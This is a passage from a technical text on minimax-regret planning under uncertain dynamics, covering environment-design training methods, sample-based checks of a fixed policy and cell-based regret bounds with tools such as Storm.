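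Mead and colleagues also built a generator, DEGen, that creates each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. The generator receives rewards throughout the attempt, so it can learn more easily which of its choices caused difficulty. DEGen roughly matched the buffer methods on ordinary 13-by-13 mazes and beat them on mazes with keys. Its advantage grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 squares wide, although every method did worse on these larger mazes. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

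DEGen also fills in the maze after the agent has moved, so it can react to the agent's random choices. The resulting policy may therefore be more cautious than a fixed maze requires.

*TRACED* (2025) improves an older regret estimate by adding a term for the agent's error in predicting what happens next. With the right weight on this term, the bound on the estimate's worst-case error is strictly tighter. But the bound still includes a constant that the new term does not reduce, and the right weight depends on properties of the environment that are hard to know.

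### Convergence without a regret bound

When both players are neural networks, training may never settle. Each network's score depends on its parameters in a complicated, non-convex way, and the two can keep reacting to each other. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid part of this problem by fixing a finite buffer of *N* levels and letting the adversary adjust only the probability of each. They also reward the adversary for spreading its probabilities:

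$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i R(\pi_x,u_i)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\ln y_i.$$

Here *x* denotes the policy's parameters, *y*ᵢ is the probability of level *u*ᵢ, and α now sets the size of the reward for spreading probability across levels. The second term is at most α ln *N*, so a small α keeps the objective close to the maximum regret on the buffer. For a fixed policy, the adversary has a single best distribution over levels, which gradient steps can find.

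Monette and colleagues prove that if the policy changes much more slowly than the adversary, training reaches a policy that small changes cannot noticeably improve. This is a local result for one fixed buffer, and a very different policy might have much lower regret.

The proof does not cover the version used in most experiments, because that version replaces levels during training and uses a different learning algorithm. It still did well in simple mazes, where true regret can be computed, and was clearly the most robust method on the hardest solvable ones. In a more varied set of grid tasks, it beat earlier methods only when it selected levels by how much the agent's results varied instead of by estimated regret.

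None of these methods provides the two bounds of the exact loop, because reinforcement learning does not guarantee a best response from either side. A low estimated regret may mean that the policy is good, the antagonist is weak, or the generator has missed the worst levels. A high estimate does not show that every policy must have high regret, because the planner may only need more training.

If the antagonist's average score were exact, the estimate would be a lower bound on the protagonist's own maximum regret. Estimates based on lucky attempts or a network's predictions are not guaranteed to be lower bounds. Researchers therefore judge these policies mainly by their performance on levels not used in training.

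## Checking a policy against the whole set

A planning method returns a policy and a figure for its maximum regret. Anyone approving the policy needs to know whether that figure covers only the dynamics used in planning, most draws from a stated distribution, or every admissible model.

These can differ widely, as they do for the coin flip between the bridges, which was the driver's best mixture for a list of two models.

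| Claim about the coin flip | Regret (hours) |
|---|---|
| under both models used in planning | 0.5 |
| in 99% of draws, with each blockage probability uniform between 0 and 1 | at most 0.74 |
| under every admissible model | at most 1 |

All three claims are true. For any threshold *t* from 0.5 to 1, the regret exceeds *t* in a fraction (1 − *t*)³/1.8 of the draws. The planning list's figure of 0.5 is therefore too low in about 7% of draws, and the regret exceeds 0.74 in just under 1%.

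A claim about a list of models can be exact, as it is when the KAPS search of Lutz and colleagues runs to completion, but it covers only those models.

### Testing on fresh draws

To support a claim about most draws, the judge needs models that the planner did not use. The judge fixes the policy and a threshold *t*, draws *N* models independently from the stated distribution, and computes the policy's regret under each.

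Suppose the policy's regret exceeds *t* on more than a share *e* of the distribution. Each draw then stays within *t* with probability below 1 − *e*, so all *N* do so with probability below (1 − *e*)^*N*. A policy this bad therefore passes with probability at most *d* if

$$(1-e)^N\le d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln(1/d)}{\ln\big(1/(1-e)\big)}.$$

For *e* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.001, *N* is 688. If none of the draws exceeds *t*, the judge can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of the distribution exceeds *t*. The formula does not depend on the number of unknown parameters or on how the planner found the policy, so the test also works for a neural network policy.

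In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, Tempo and Dabbene (1997) derived explicit sample sizes for control systems that were much smaller than the classical sample sizes. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) shows that the size given here is both necessary and sufficient.

The judge does not have to choose the threshold *t* in advance. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) gives a version of the result in which *t* is the largest value in the sample. Applied to the 100 new models that Rigter and colleagues used for each problem, this version supports the weaker claim that, with 99% confidence, at most 4.5% of further draws from the same source would give a higher regret than the largest they measured.

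A test that allows no failures can reject good policies. A policy that exceeds *t* on 0.5% of the distribution meets the 1% limit, but it has only a 3% chance of passing 688 draws without a failure. Alamo and colleagues also give sample sizes for tests that allow some failures. Allowing one failure raises *N* from 688 to 920. The judge has to set the number of allowed failures before seeing the results.

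When an evaluator can only simulate the environments, the policy's regret in each one is uncertain. In 2024 work on certifiably robust policies, Schnitzer and colleagues trained policies on 300 environments and, for most benchmarks, tested them on 300 others. They knew the test environments only through simulated runs, up to a million in each.

At 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments would fall below the guaranteed performance. With exact values for all 300 environments, the bound would have been 1.5%. The measured share was between 0.2% and 0.5%, so the guarantee was valid but conservative. These figures concern performance, and a test of regret would also need an upper bound on the best attainable value in each environment.

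### Why the planning samples don't count

The formula applies to a policy fixed before the draws, but the planner chose this policy because it did well on the planning models. Suppose there are 20 candidate policies, and each exceeds the threshold on 2% of the distribution, independently of the others. With 100 draws, any one candidate has a 13% chance of never exceeding the threshold. The chance that at least one of the 20 never exceeds it is 94%, and a planner who picks the candidate with the best record will then pick one of these.

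The scenario bound allows for this selection, which is why the driver needed 1,119 planning models for the guarantee that 688 fresh ones provide.

The same issue arises when a policy fails the test and the planner uses the failures to improve it. The failures become planning models, so the new policy needs new draws. Repeated attempts also give bad policies more chances to pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues compensate by allowing a smaller error probability at each successive attempt. With *e* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.001, one version of their rule requires 741 draws for the first attempt, 880 for the second and 1,202 for the tenth. This keeps the probability of ever passing a bad policy below 0.001.

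Testing usually takes less computation than planning, because each model used for planning enlarges the optimisation problem, while a model used for testing requires only one regret calculation. *Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2017) exploits this by planning with a small sample, testing the result on separate draws, and starting again with new samples if it fails.

If each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a good solution and the test never errs, the method needs 1.67 attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion. Calafiore also analyses a realistic test that can err. The theory requires a convex problem, so in an MDP it suits a planner who mixes complete policies.

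Like the scenario bound, a passed test does not limit the regret in the remaining 1% of the distribution. If a rare model could cause serious harm, the judge needs a bound for the whole set.

### Bounding regret cell by cell

For a whole-set bound, the judge divides the admissible set into cells that together cover all of it. In each cell *C*, the judge subtracts the policy's lowest value from the highest optimal value:

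$$\sup_{u\in\mathcal U}R(\pi,u)\;\le\;\max_{C}\Big[\sup_{u\in C}V_u^{*}-\inf_{u\in C}V_u^{\pi}\Big].$$

The two values may come from different dynamics within the cell, so the difference can overstate the regret but never understate it.

Robust dynamic programming can safely bound both values. The judge replaces each transition probability with the interval of values it takes in the cell. One calculation then uses the probabilities within these intervals that are best for the benchmark, and the other uses those that are worst for the policy.

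Take the courier who gives up after one unanswered ring. If nobody answers with probability *x*, this policy is worth 1 − *x*. The benchmark is to keep trying, and the regret is *x*(1 − *x*)/(4 − *x*), as calculated earlier. Both values fall as *x* rises. In a cell from *a* to *a* + *h*, the benchmark's highest value is therefore at the left end and the policy's lowest value is at the right end:

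$$\frac{4(1-a)}{4-a}-(1-a-h)=\frac{a(1-a)}{4-a}+h.$$

The bound for the cell is the regret at its left end plus its width.

| Cells | Width | Largest regret at the grid points | Upper bound from the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0714 | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0718 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0718 | 0.073 |

The true maximum is 0.0718. Eleven grid points come very close to it, but the judge can't tell this from the grid alone. With ten cells, the judge can prove only that the maximum is at most 0.171. Almost all of the excess comes from comparing the benchmark at one value of *x* with the policy at another.

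Using the same *x* for both gives a much tighter bound. The courier's regret changes at most a third as fast as *x*, so within a cell it exceeds the regret at the midpoint by at most a sixth of the cell's width. With ten cells, the upper bound is 0.088.

A proof that limits a policy's regret over the whole set needs cells that cover the set and a calculation in each cell that accounts for every model in it. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* computes the optimal value only at each cell's midpoint, so its cell scores are not proven limits on regret. For example, if a policy has the same value under all dynamics, its score is its regret at the midpoint, and its regret elsewhere in the cell may be higher.

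### Splitting only the worst cells

Suppose the judge wants to prove that the courier's regret is at most 0.072. Equal cells would have to be about 0.0002 wide, so the judge would need 4,921 of them. The judge can instead start with the whole interval and halve only the cells whose bound is above 0.072. This takes 1,181 calculations and ends with 591 cells. Their widths range from 1/16 near *x* = 0 to 1/8,192 near the worst case.

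If a calculation at a single point gives a regret above 0.072, the judge can stop, because the claim is false.

How much repeated halving saves depends on how tight the limit is. To prove a limit of 0.08, the judge needs 122 equal cells, whereas repeated halving takes 137 calculations. Halving is much better when the limit is close to the true maximum. If the regret has a single smooth peak, making the margin between the limit and the maximum 100 times smaller requires about 100 times as many equal cells but only about 10 times as many unequal ones.

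With six unknown parameters, these factors become 10¹² and 10⁶, so splitting helps greatly, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Halving a cell along each of 20 parameters produces about a million new cells. Splitting along a few parameters at a time avoids this jump, but the bound may take many rounds to improve much.

A good policy can also be harder to check than a bad one. Minimising the maximum regret tends to lower the highest peak in regret until other peaks are equally high, and the judge then needs small cells around all of them. For example, the driver's best mixture has a regret of 12/17 of an hour at each of three corners of the cube.

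### Tools and how far they scale

Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic models, can prove bounds on a fixed policy's value by parameter lifting, a form of the cell method. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain whose only unknowns are the parameters. For each region of parameter values, Storm replaces the parametric probabilities with intervals, bounds the policy's value, and splits the region if the bound is too loose.

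*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a chain that reaches its target with probability *p*(1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and *q* between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175, at *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7.

With separate intervals, the provider can use *p* = 0.6 at the first step and *p* = 0.3 at the second, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. This worst case is impossible, as in the wind model, and the bound is too high to prove that the probability is below 0.2. Storm can prove this by splitting the region and checking at least six interval models.

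Heck and colleagues can avoid the splitting by merging the two steps that use *p*. The merged step has probability *p*(1 − *p*), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 throughout the region. The upper bound of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 is now exact, and one interval model is enough.

In their main experiments, the group used gradient search to find a bad case. Storm then had an hour per problem to prove that no other parameter values were worse by more than a small margin. For the smallest margin, 0.00001, merging steps made a large difference on some models. In one family, Storm verified a 100-parameter model in two seconds with merging, but ran out of time on a five-parameter model without it.

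Another test had 16 yes-or-no parameters and two continuous ones. Storm took 0.62 seconds to verify all 65,536 combinations together, compared with 699 seconds to check them one at a time.

The large savings came from models in which merging removed most of the repeated uses of a parameter. When the repeated uses lie on loops or far apart, merging may not remove them and the program has to split regions again, so a model with 100 parameters can still be hard.

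The older, standard version of parameter lifting also requires the extreme values to occur at the corners of each region. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends this method to models with random waiting times. Where a repeated parameter would break the corner condition, the paper adds parameters to restore it and shows that the method can still reach any desired precision.

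The discussion so far concerns only the value of a single policy. Bounding its regret also requires an upper bound on the optimal value in each cell, which interval-MDP methods such as PRISM's can provide. This is feasible for large models, since Schnitzer and colleagues needed under two minutes for one such calculation on the larger Mars rover model. However, a tight bound on regret may require repeating the calculation in thousands of cells.

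Song and Marrero's cell method directly bounds the loss relative to the optimum. Their algorithm proposes policies in several ways, including solving the minimax problem for a finite list of models, but the guarantee depends only on the cells.

### Diagnosing a suspicious result

Worst cases often lie on the boundary of the admissible set. This need not signal a problem, but it means the maximum regret depends on where the planner drew that boundary. Suppose the driver has only the two bridges and always takes bridge 1. The worst dynamics combine the highest allowed *q*₁ with the lowest allowed *q*₂. Moving each limit outwards by 0.05 adds 0.1 hours to the maximum regret, so the judge should ask what evidence supports the limits.

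If enlarging the set slightly changes the policy, that change may not matter either. Suppose *q*₁ lies between 0.20 and 0.40 and *q*₂ between 0.20 and 0.41. A driver who must pick one bridge takes bridge 1, which has a maximum regret of 0.20 hours, compared with 0.21 for bridge 2. Raising the upper limit on *q*₁ to 0.42 switches the choice to bridge 2. But a driver who stays with bridge 1 has a maximum regret only 0.01 hours (36 seconds) higher than one who switches.

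| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regret jumps on fresh samples | The planning list lacks important models, or the policy fits the list too closely | Add the failing models to the list, plan again, and test on new draws |
| The worst model sits on the set's boundary | Regret is still rising where the set ends | Check the evidence for that limit, then move it and recalculate the regret |
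| The worst model is physically impossible | The set treats linked probabilities as independent | Model the shared parameters or add constraints that link the probabilities, then plan and search again |
| Repeated searches disagree | Some searches stopped at a local maximum | Keep the highest regret found, restart from other benchmarks, and use cells to obtain an upper bound |
| A small enlargement of the set changes the policy | Two policies are almost tied, or the new dynamics have a different best policy | Compare both policies on the larger set; if their maximum regrets differ substantially, establish whether the new dynamics are possible |
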